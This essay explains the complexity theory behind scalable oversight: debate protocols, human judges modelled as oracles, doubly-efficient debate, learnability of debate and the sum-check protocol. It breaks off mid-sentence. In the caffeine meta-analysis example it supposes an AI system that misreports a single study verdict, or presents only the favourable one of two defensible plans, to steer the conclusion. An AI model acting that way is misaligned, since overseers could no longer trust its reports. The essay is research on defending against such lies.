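# Human judges as oracles in the complexity theory of scalable oversight

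## Background: proofs, judges and complexity classes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. One branch of research on it borrows from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Researchers in this branch design protocols, which are fixed rules that let a person reach a correct verdict with help from AI systems that may be lying. To prove anything about a protocol, they need a mathematical model of the person. Much recent work uses an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Earlier work used an ordinary algorithm, and the case for the oracle starts from the assumptions behind that choice.

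*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, and only a human can judge whether a passage is right, so a lawyer would have to read a very long document carefully to produce a single training label. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and returns one bit for each law, indicating whether it was broken. In both cases the expert's attention is scarce, and a good protocol uses very little of it.

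Such a protocol has a judge, the person who has final authority, and a verifier, the simple procedure that runs the exchange and decides what to ask the judge. The prover is the AI system that tries to convince the verifier. Some work merges the judge and the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, makes the person the verifier and allows for errors in the person's checks. Most of the formal work keeps the two roles separate, and the verifier is an efficient algorithm that asks the human a few well-chosen questions.

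### Interactive proofs

Theorists began studying interactive proofs in the 1980s, for reasons unrelated to AI. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a prover that has a great deal of it and that the verifier has no reason to trust.

Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

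An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a correct claim, and sound, meaning that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a person, these conditions look very much like what safe training requires.

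### Circuits and black boxes

A Turing machine is the standard idealisation of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine with two states can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It moves along the tape and changes state at every 1, and the state it ends in gives the answer.

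A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates through which bits pass once. For example, if three reviewers each vote 0 or 1, six gates are enough to build a circuit that outputs 1 when they disagree.

| Gate | Rule | Value for votes 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| g1 | x OR y | 1 |
| g2 | g1 OR z | 1 |
| g3 | x AND y | 0 |
| g4 | g3 AND z | 0 |
| g5 | NOT g4 | 1 |
| g6 (output) | g2 AND g5 | 1 |

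A device with the same truth table as the circuit can be sealed in a box with three switches and a lamp. The lamp stays dark when the switches are all 0 or all 1, and lights for the other six settings. The box is as good as the circuit for anyone who wants the output for a single setting, because they can set the switches and look at the lamp.

The difference appears with claims about the function as a whole, such as the claim that exactly two settings leave the lamp dark. Someone who can see the wiring can confirm this with a short argument, since g2 is 0 only when all three reviewers vote 0, and g4 is 1 only when all three vote 1. Someone who has only the box must try all eight settings, because the first seven results don't determine the eighth. With forty reviewers, the circuit has eighty gates and the argument is just as short, but the box has 2⁴⁰ settings, about 1.1 trillion.

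Visible gates also let a verifier settle a dispute by reading only a few bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let one debater write down the value of every gate and the other point to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads only that gate's number, its claimed value and the values of its two inputs. This takes log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The method works because everyone knows the circuit, so the verifier already knows whether the gate is an AND or an OR and which wires lead into it. It does not work for a black box, because the debaters have no intermediate values to point to.

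An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can write a question on its tape and receive the answer from a sealed box in one step, however much work the answer would otherwise take. If the box answers "is essay A better than essay B?", the machine can pick the best of eight essays in seven questions by keeping the winner of each comparison, provided the answers are consistent. Anyone can inspect this procedure, but the judgments of quality are made inside the box.

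### Four complexity classes

A complexity class is the set of yes-or-no problems that a given type of machine can solve within a given limit on a resource such as time or memory. The limit depends on n, the length of the question, and a "polynomial" limit grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. For example, a machine can check a list of names for duplicates by comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons for a thousand names.

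NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take values that make it true. With a hundred variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to search, but someone who is given a correct combination can check it by substituting the values and evaluating the formula.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. The first player wins if the formula ends up true, the second wins otherwise, and the problem is to decide whether the first can force a win. The formula "x differs from y" can be made true, but if the first player sets x and the second then sets y, the second wins by copying the first player's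 value. A machine can solve any such game by working through the lines of play one at a time and remembering only the current one, though this may take exponential time.

NEXP resembles NP, except that the proof and the time to check it may grow exponentially. For example, a short program might compute whether any two regions of a map with 2⁵⁰ regions share a border. The problem is to decide, given only the program, whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A valid colouring would prove that it can, but it would have about 10¹⁵ entries.

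Each of these classes contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P. They believe but have not proved that NP and PSPACE are also larger than P. AI systems have recently made claims related to this question. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for satisfying formulas that, if correct, runs faster than most theorists thought possible. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* noted that its running time is still not polynomial, and independent reviewers were examining the proof. In November, Anthropic's Claude claimed a proof about a related algebraic problem, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* still listed P versus NP among the great unanswered questions.

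In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs, in which a polynomial-time verifier questions one all-powerful prover, can check any claim in PSPACE and nothing beyond it. The verifier can therefore learn who wins a game that it could never analyse alone. However, the task must have a precise mathematical definition that the proof can break into parts, and this condition matters for oversight.

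### Debate with an algorithm for a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue in a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues' running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the customer won't get a passport in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, instead of listing every consideration about the two places. If both sides play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical,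 that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

To find out which problems such a game could solve in principle, they replaced the human with H, an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question and the debate and outputs one bit. This makes the judge the same thing as a verifier. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. If H answers the question q alone, the method solves the problems in P. If one debater may offer a statement x, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H(q, x) true, so the method solves the problems in NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the first debater needs an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which takes the method one level above NP. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate becomes the formula game, and the method solves the problems in PSPACE.

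Counting primes shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She must say how the total divides between the lower and upper half, and she claims 11 below 32 and 8 from 32 to 63. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. She divides that range in turn, and the false prime has to go somewhere:

- from 48 to 63 she claims 4 primes, where there are 3;
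- from 48 to 55 she claims 2, where there is 1;
- from 48 to 51 she claims 1, where there are none;
- between 50 and 51 she has to choose, and picks 51.

The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. He has checked a handful of sums and tested one number. To count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would split the range a hundred times, while a direct count would have to check about 10³⁰ numbers. Alice can win only by giving the true total at the start.

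The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, with polynomially many steps, solves the problem. The theorist picks a judge to fit the problem. For counting primes, the judge tests whether a number is prime, and for a game of Go, it applies the rules of Go. An AI company, however, has to use the people it can hire. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies only, and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE.

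The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a program as the judge. Two agents argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing single pixels to an image classifier that could see nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels revealed, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These are real gains for a weak judge, but they are little evidence of how debate would work with human judges, who can misread an argument in ways a digit classifier cannot.

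### The same yardstick for other proposals

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied this method to a range of training proposals. He assumed that the human is a polynomial-time algorithm that can solve exactly the problems in P, and that training yields an optimal model with unlimited computing power. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for each problem in the class, the human has some polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly.

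| Proposal | How the human takes part | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies the human's answers | P |
| Debate | The human judges two opposed debaters | PSPACE |
| Amplification | The model imitates a human who may consult the model | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling | Trained models help the human to evaluate the next one | PSPACE |
| Market making | One model predicts the human's conclusion, another offers arguments to shift the prediction | EXP |
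| Debate with cross-examination | A debater may question independent copies of the other | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages may refer to texts of any length | R |

EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and R is the class of problems that an algorithm can decide given enough time and memory. The entries in Hubinger's list are lower bounds. For amplification without pointers, a later proof raised the bound to EXP, and Hubinger marked his list as out of date.

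To find the output of a Turing machine with polynomial memory, the human in the amplification proof takes the contents of the machine's tape, carries out one step, and asks the model about the result. The optimal model answers as the human would, by carrying out another step and asking another question, and this repeats until the machine halts. Pointers let the tape grow too long to fit in a message, which is why amplification with pointers can solve every problem in R.

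Readers of Hubinger's post disagreed about how literally to take this. One remarked that a person can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability in general is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas a person has a limited amount of time. Another objection was that if no machine anyone can build solves problems outside P, then no real model will be optimal at a PSPACE task, and a guarantee about optimal models will not apply to it. Hubinger accepted that such guarantees need not carry over to real models, but he did not count this against the proposals. He thought they needed further guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum, and he offered his proofs as something like analogies for comparing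 how powerful the proposals are in theory.

That defence is reasonable for the human's speed and stamina, but H also differs from a person in a way that a more modest time limit would not fix. H is an algorithm, so it can be written down. Anyone who has the text can draw its circuit, point to a gate, and reason about answers that H has never given. No such text exists for a lawyer deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. Training can use only the lawyer's answers, which is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues meant in 2023 when they described human feedback as black-box access. The proofs therefore need something other than a readable algorithm to represent the lawyer.

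## The human judge as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the lawyer by an oracle, written O. The mathematics doesn't model the lawyer's reasoning, so any theorem about the protocol must hold however the lawyer thinks. Computer scientists represented people as oracles in computations well before anyone proposed AI debate.

### The human-assisted Turing machine

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, presented the human-assisted Turing machine, a complexity model that gives part of the work to a person and counts that part separately. They wanted to classify the problems that AI researchers call hard, such as understanding language, which fall outside ordinary complexity theory because they have no formal definition. *Eyal Amir*, a University of Illinois description of the project, lists interpreting the intentions of laws and lawmakers among the things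 that people do easily and AI systems struggled with at the time.

*Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) retells an example from Shahaf and Amir. A machine has n samples, each with a number attached. A sample belongs to class 1 if its number is above some threshold and to class 0 otherwise. The machine isn't given the threshold, but a person can classify any sample correctly. The machine sorts the samples by number and queries the person about the middle one. The answer "1" settles every sample above it, and "0" settles every sample below it. The machine then queries the middle of whatever remains, and repeats this until every sample is classified. With 1,000 samples, ten queries are enough. If each query takes the person a minute, that is ten minutes of work, compared with nearly seventeen hours to classify every sample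 individually.

Ordinary running time doesn't reflect this saving. Sorting takes about n log n steps, so by that measure sorting first is slower than asking n questions. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) later introduced a "Human Oracle Model" in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* to quantify the human work in an algorithm, and used it to compare several existing systems. In *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort*, Crouser, Franklin and colleagues (2017) describe an algorithm's complexity as a pair, the number of questions to the human and the amount of machine computation. Asking about every item gives (n, n), and sorting first gives (log n, n log n).

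This work assumes that the machine follows its program and the person answers truthfully, whereas oversight has to work even when AI systems may lie. The saving also depends on the threshold, which lets one answer determine hundreds of others. A lawyer's verdict on one clause doesn't determine the verdict on the next, so a protocol for contracts needs another source of savings.

### The oracle and the plan

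Formally, O is a function from strings of l bits to a single bit, O: {0,1}ˡ → {0,1}. A question is any text that fits into l bits, and the answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. At eight bits per character, a question that quotes 3,000 characters of a contract needs l = 24,000. The sealed box with three switches is one oracle with l = 3. There are 2⁸ = 256 oracles of that size, because each of the eight settings can give either answer. A proof that assumes nothing about O covers all 256 of them and every oracle on 24,000 bits, so applying it to a lawyer's answers doesn't require a theory of how lawyers think.

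The plan M is an oracle machine that queries O. In practice, it is a list of instructions in ordinary language. Given an input x, it outputs one bit, written M^O(x). M takes T steps, and each query counts as one step, so it can ask the judge at most T questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let O represent other feedback that the plan cannot compute, such as search results, sensor readings and responses from other software.

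Adding O to the classes P and NP gives two kinds of task:

- P^O contains the problems that some plan can solve in polynomial time with access to O. A person has written the instructions, and the AI system carries them out.
- NP^O contains the problems for which a plan can check a proposed solution in polynomial time with access to O. The answer for x is "yes" exactly when there is some text w, of polynomial length, for which M^O(x, w) = 1. The text w is called a witness. The AI system has to find it and argue for it.

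Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that NP^O tasks are arguably the most important for safety. In one such task, an AI system proposes a course of action and gives a long argument that it will work. A person with unlimited patience could check every step of that argument by following M.

In both classes, the correct answer depends on O. It is M^O(x), the result of following the plan with the judge's real answers, and the protocol is designed only to produce that result. If a company replaces a lenient lawyer with a strict one, the correct answers change.

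### A meta-analysis with a judge in it

In the main example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. The input x is the scientific literature.

| Step of the plan | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Search for studies on caffeine and learning in college students | Outside feedback, which also comes through O |
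| Discard any study with a clear methodological flaw | One query to the judge per study |
| Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks | Mechanical if the study states its design plainly, otherwise a query |
| Pool the results with a random-effects model, a standard way of averaging studies that differ | Mechanical |
| Use meta-regression to measure what makes the studies differ | Mechanical once the plan names the factors to test |

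The paper classifies the question about flaws as a query and search results as part of O. The other entries follow from its definitions.

Suppose the search returns 200 studies and an expert needs an hour to look for flaws in each. Checking one meta-analysis then takes 200 hours, or five working weeks, while the statistics take a computer a few seconds. Spot checks don't solve this, because a single answer can decide the result. Suppose three studies of equal precision survive, with effects of +3, +1 and −2 exam points. Their average is about +0.7, so caffeine appears to help. If the judge finds a clear flaw in the +3 study, the average becomes −0.5 and caffeine appears to hurt. To reach a particular conclusion, an AI system would need to misreport only one verdict, and an expert who checked ten of the 200 studies at random would miss it 95% of the time.

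In a second version, the researcher supplies no plan and instead asks the AI system to devise one, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification are the witness w. M's instructions are now to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to execute the plan. The judge has to answer more questions than before, such as whether six weeks is a sensible minimum.

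This version has a weakness because NP^O requires only that some acceptable witness exists. One defensible plan might indicate that caffeine helps, while an equally defensible one indicates that it doesn't. The answer then counts as "yes", and an AI system can present the favourable plan without making a false statement. The same problem occurs in science when analysts try several methods and publish the one that worked. To prevent it, the researcher would have to add an instruction to M, such as a query about whether the judge would have chosen a different plan.

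### Whose questions count

The verifier and both debaters have access to the oracle O. In practice, a human rater answers the verifier's queries, while the debaters predict what a person would answer, using what they learned from their training data or from earlier debates. Only the verifier's queries count towards the human effort required.

In the caffeine example, debater A can write out all 200 verdicts without consulting a person. Debater B compares them with its own predictions and objects to the verdict on, say, study 57. The verifier then sends only that study to a human rater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the number of questions people must answer need not grow with the length of the plan.

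The debaters need this access because without it an honest A could not fill in the verdicts and an honest B could not recognise a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters' predictions match the judge's answers on every query, but admit that this may overestimate AI systems. They leave open whether an approximately correct oracle O′ would be enough for the debaters.

Human raters take part only during training. Their answers decide who wins each debate, and so which behaviour training reinforces. Once the system is in use, the two debaters, A and B, still argue, but no person answers queries. Users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw. Safety then depends on B having learned to object when it should, and on B continuing to do so without a rater to reward it.

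### The definition of doubly-efficient debate

A debate has two debaters, A and B, and a verifier V, who all receive the same input x. A argues that the answer is "yes" and B that it is "no". In each round, both debaters send a message, which may depend on x, all earlier messages and the answers of the oracle O. After the last round, V outputs 1 if it accepts A's claim and 0 if it rejects it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol as one in which the honest A and B run in time P_time, while V runs in time V_time and makes q queries. The protocol solves a problem if there are two numbers c and s, with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0, that satisfy both of these conditions:

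- Completeness: if the answer is "yes", then the honest A makes V output 1 with probability at least c, whatever strategy its opponent uses.
- Soundness: if the answer is "no", then against the honest B, no strategy makes V output 1 with probability above s.

The time limit P_time applies only to the honest debater, and the dishonest one must lose even with unlimited computation. This makes precise the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying. In the original debate proposal, that hope was an empirical claim about people and arguments, but here theorists can prove it for a particular protocol, provided the debaters can predict O.

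The gap between c and s matters more than their exact values, because V can repeat the debate and take the majority result. If c is 0.6 and s is 0.4, the majority result of 101 debates is correct about 98% of the time, but V needs 101 times as many queries.

Debate is doubly efficient when both the honest debaters and the verifier are fast. The honest debaters' running time, P_time, must be polynomial in the input length n. The verifier's running time, V_time, must be at most linear in n and the query length l. The number of queries q must be sublinear, and ideally constant. The original version of debate let the debaters compute without limit, so the winning strategy it guaranteed could be one that no real system could carry out.

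Doubly-efficient debate is supposed to produce M^O(x), the conclusion that the judge's own verdicts lead to when someone follows the plan to the end, with little more work from the judge than answering one question. Two simpler methods fall short of this. V could carry out the whole plan itself and ask the judge about all 200 studies, which gives M^O(x) but requires every human judgment in the plan. Or V could ask the judge only "Does caffeine improve learning?" That takes the judge little work, but the reply is an offhand opinion that can easily differ from M^O(x).

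### What the oracle expresses

In the earlier theory, one algorithm H played both the judge and the verifier, so a second of the expert's attention counted the same as a second of computing. Treating the judge as an oracle separates the two roles, so theorists can say exactly how many human judgements a debate needs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, gives this as a reason for the change.

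An oracle can also represent judgement that has no stated rules. No list of criteria captures what makes a flaw "clear", but the expert only needs to be able to look at a study and say whether it has such a flaw.

Finally, the judge can settle only questions that fit into l bits. A 400-page contract does not fit, so the plan has to divide it into passages and combine the verdicts. The theory does not help with a task that nobody can divide in this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* responds to the objection that some AI computations may have no breakdown into steps a human can judge. It appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, so a version of that work in human-sized steps should exist and be at most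 polynomially longer. The post concedes that the polynomial might be n¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰ steps even for n = 2. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a breakdown exists, but not that any AI system could write it out.

The same reply makes clear that theorists who use the oracle treat the human as a black box because nobody has the human's program, not because of a claim about the nature of the mind. They readily accept that a human is a computation. Crouser and colleagues gave the same reason for the black box in 2017, and expected people to remain "(somewhat finicky) black boxes" until scientists understand the brain much better.

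### Assumptions built into the model

The basic model assumes that each question has one fixed answer. If the verifier sends study 57 to the judge on Monday and again on Friday, O returns the same bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the answers vary at random.

O has no memory either. Its answer depends only on the text of the query, so anything the judge needs to know has to be in that text. A human-assisted Turing machine can model the human with or without memory. In a conversation of 100 sentences, a person who remembers everything reads 100 sentences, while a person who forgets everything has to reread the whole history with each new sentence, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences.

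The third assumption, that every query counts the same, removes that difference. Deciding whether a comma is in the right place counts as one query, and so does deciding whether a clinical trial is sound. A protocol with a constant q could still require a lot of work from the judge if the debaters always disputed the hardest question in the plan. The judge also can't reply with a question. As Crouser, Ottley and Chang observe, a person may want more information before deciding, but an oracle has to answer from the input alone.

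### Do the debaters know the judge?

The model assumes that debaters can predict the judge, but real systems have to learn to do so. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that theorists have analysed debate between players who already know the judge, even though debate is meant to be a training method. If the debaters knew the judge completely, they would also know the correct answers and would have nothing to learn from training. The researchers add that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes more from what the systems have learned than from raw computing power.

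In their model, the judge is a function v that reads a question x and a complete debate and returns 0 or 1. One debater, the Proposer, predicts an answer and defends it with arguments p¹, …, pⁿ. The other, the Responder, replies to each with r¹, …, rⁿ. The answer y is correct for x if the Proposer can force the verdict y whatever the Responder says:

∃p¹ ∀r¹ … ∃pⁿ ∀rⁿ v(x, p¹, r¹, …, pⁿ, rⁿ) = y

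Lechner and colleagues consider only judges for whom exactly one y has this property for each x, so each judge determines the correct answer to every question. The debaters know a class of possible judges but not which of them they face. In each round they receive a question, predict the answer, debate and see the verdict. They never see the correct answer, and the verdict may differ from it if one of them argued badly. Lechner and colleagues measure success by the number of wrong predictions.

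The first main result concerns debaters who cooperate to find the truth. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension of a class of judges as the largest number of wrong predictions that a hostile environment can force by choosing questions and verdicts, as long as the verdicts fit some judge in the class. They calculate it from a tree whose branches are the debaters' possible moves and whose nodes hold the verdict and the next question. They prove that the best deterministic strategy makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

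When the debaters are opposed, the outcome depends on each one's goal. In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly and the Proposer has two possible arguments, one of them conclusive. If the Proposer uses the conclusive argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer uses the other, the judge repeats the Responder's reply. The debaters know neither the correct answer nor which argument is conclusive, so there are four possible judges.

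Suppose the Responder tries to minimise its defeats in the worst case. It loses every round whatever it does against a Proposer that always has the conclusive argument, so all its strategies are equally good by this standard, including always agreeing. With probability ¼, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the Responder always agrees, the judge accepts the wrong answer and neither debater has a reason to change, so 1,000 rounds produce at least 250 wrong predictions on average. If the Responder always contradicts the Proposer instead, every wrong combination of answer and argument loses immediately, and the Proposer fails only 1.5 times on average before finding the right one.

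Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters should minimise regret, which does not count the Responder's losses to arguments that no reply could beat. They show that the number of wrong predictions is never more than the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

Even this doesn't guarantee success. In another example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can get half of all predictions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The judge reveals the answer to one special question whatever anyone argues. The answer to every other question is known to be 0, but the Proposer has to guess which argument will prove it, so in the worst case it loses half the rounds. A Proposer that also tosses a coin every time it gets the special question does no worse than that, so it still counts as optimal. A Proposer that remembered the special answer would be just as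 optimal and would make at most one mistake, even without cooperation. The problem in both examples seems to be that debaters are judged only by their worst case, which gives them no reason to avoid needless errors. Training that rewards each win would give them a reason to avoid those errors.

The results about mistaken judges are harder to dismiss. Lechner and colleagues let the verdict be wrong in up to k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels apart from k errors, the number of the learner's mistakes can stay close to k. In debate, the number grows in proportion to kd for some classes of judges, where d is the learning dimension, and a randomised strategy can keep it to at most 16kd on average.

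One of their examples shows why errors do so much damage. Every question has the same correct answer and four possible debates. The judge gives the wrong verdict on one of the four, and the debaters can't tell which. Since three verdicts in four are right, they can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. But if a random third of the rounds return the wrong verdict regardless of the debate, the share of wrong verdicts rises to ⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½, and the verdicts carry no information. Over 3k rounds with k corrupted verdicts, the debaters can only guess, and they make 1.5k mistakes on average.

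Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly answer the objection by noting that debaters start as pre-trained models with extensive knowledge of human judgement. In the examples where learning fails badly, the judge's behaviour on one question often gives no information about the next, whereas a lawyer who finds one clause ambiguous will probably find a similar one ambiguous too. It is uncertain how far this helps, because Lechner and colleagues don't estimate the learning dimension of any human judge.

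Oversight would still be necessary even if a debater knew the judge perfectly. A debater that can predict all 200 verdicts in the caffeine study can still lie about one of them without the researcher knowing. Doubly-efficient debate is a defence against this kind of lie.

The objection is strongest when applied to human labor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues equate the human labor needed for training with q, the number of queries the verifier makes, but q covers only one debate. If the debaters need N debates to learn how the judge answers, people have to answer qN questions. With one question per debate, 100,000 debates require 100,000 human answers. The definition of doubly-efficient debate places no limit on N.

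## Why a single prover needs to see inside the judge

A protocol with one AI system would be simpler than a debate, because nobody would have to train an opponent or assume that one of two systems tells the truth. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover (IP is the class of problems with such proofs). However, the verifier in Shamir's proof has to read the formula that defines the problem, and its last step is a calculation that nobody can carry out on a human judge.

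### From a formula to a polynomial

A prover claims that exactly 5 of the 8 ways of setting the variables in (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ to 0 or 1 make the formula true. A verifier could try all 8, but could not try every setting of a formula with 100 variables. The method below would take 100 rounds for that larger formula.

It starts with arithmetisation, which replaces each gate with arithmetic:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x;
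- x AND y becomes xy;
- x OR y becomes x + y − xy.

For 0s and 1s, the results are the same as those of the gates. For example, 1 OR 1 becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The whole formula becomes the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

which equals 1 for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for the rest. The prover's claim is now that the eight values of g add up to 5.

The formula's variables can only be 0 or 1, but anyone can evaluate g at other numbers. For example, g(10, 7, 5) = 70 + 5 − 350 = −275. This number has no logical meaning, but it is useful because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. A prover who lies about the eight values will therefore almost certainly be wrong at a random point elsewhere.

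To keep the numbers small, both parties calculate modulo 97, adding or subtracting multiples of 97 until the result lies between 0 and 96. For example, −275 becomes 16. The modulus must be a prime number larger than any possible count, and the count here is at most 8.

### The sum-check protocol

The prover and verifier eliminate one variable per round. In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ open, adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 2 + x₁. The verifier checks that the values of 2 + x₁ at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to 5. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, in this case 10, and substitutes it for x₁. Since 2 + 10 = 12, the prover now has to show that g(10, x₂, x₃) adds up to 12 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The next two rounds eliminate x₂ and x₃ in the same way, with 7 and 5 as the random numbers.

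The table follows this honest prover and a lying one that claims a count of 6. All values are modulo 97.

| Round and random number | Honest prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Value at the random number | Lying prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 add up to | Value at the random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with 10 | 2 + x₁ | 5 | 12 | 2 + 2x₁ | 6 | 22 |
| 2, with 7 | 1 + 10x₂ | 12 | 71 | 1 + 20x₂ | 22 | 44 |
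| 3, with 5 | 70 + 28x₃ | 71 | 16 | 43 + 55x₃ | 44 | 27 |

After the third round no variables are left, and the honest prover has committed to g(10, 7, 5) = 16. The verifier now reads the formula and computes the value itself. The AND gate gives 10 × 7 = 70, and the OR gate gives 70 + 5 − 350, which is 16, so the verifier accepts. Until this step the verifier has only compared the prover's messages with each other, so this calculation is the only one that checks them against the formula.

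The lying prover passes every check in the table but fails this one, because it has committed itself to 27. It could not send 2 + x₁ in the first round, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so it had to send a different line. Two different lines cross at most once, which means the false line gives the true value for at most one of the 97 numbers that the verifier might pick. For 2 + 2x₁ that number is 0. Any other pick leaves the prover with a new false claim, in this case that the remaining sum is 22. The prover escapes only if the verifier happens to pick such a number in one of the three rounds, and the chance of that is at most 3/97, about 3%. With a prime near 10¹⁸, the chance is about 3 in 10¹⁸.

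This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. A nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at a random point with probability at most d/p, where p is the number of values each variable can take. The lemma applies to the difference between the true polynomial and the false one. If a variable occurs many times in the formula, the prover sends curves instead of lines. Two curves can cross more often than two lines, so the parties need a larger prime p.

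The verifier must also draw each random number only after it has received the prover's polynomial, as *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) specifies. A lying prover that knew the number would be 10 could send 74 + 52x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as the lie requires, but its value at 10 is the true one, 12. The prover could then answer honestly for the remaining rounds and win.

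### What the full theorem adds

Counting the settings that make a formula true is enough to settle some important claims, such as the claim that there are none. PSPACE also contains the formula game, in which the prover has to establish statements of the form "for some x₁, for every x₂, ...".

Arithmetisation also covers the quantifiers "for every" and "for some". "For every x₂" means that the statement holds for x₂ = 0 AND for x₂ = 1, so the prover multiplies the two polynomials. Similarly, "for some x₁" becomes an OR. Each such step can double the degree, so after 50 steps a polynomial could have degree 2⁵⁰, far too high for the prover to write it down.

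One remedy is for the parties to replace every higher power of a variable with the variable itself after each step. This doesn't change any values at 0 and 1, because x² = x there, and the verifier checks the replacement at another random point. The exchange still ends with the verifier evaluating the formula at numbers such as 10, 7 and 5.

### A question for a person inside the formula

Suppose that x₁ indicates whether a contract has an indemnity clause, x₂ whether it has a cap on liability, and x₃ whether the client is insured. A lawyer acts as an oracle, O(x₁, x₂), that decides whether the two clauses protect the client. The client is safe if O(x₁, x₂) OR x₃ is true. This lawyer says yes exactly when the contract has both clauses, so her answers match an AND gate's. The count is still 5, and an honest prover can send the same three polynomials as before.

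In the last step, the verifier needs the lawyer's answer at (10, 7). It can show her a contract with or without each clause, but no contract corresponds to a first variable of 10 and a second of 7. Any number she gave would help only if it lay on the same low-degree polynomial as her real answers.

Such a polynomial does exist. For any judge who answers two-bit questions, it is

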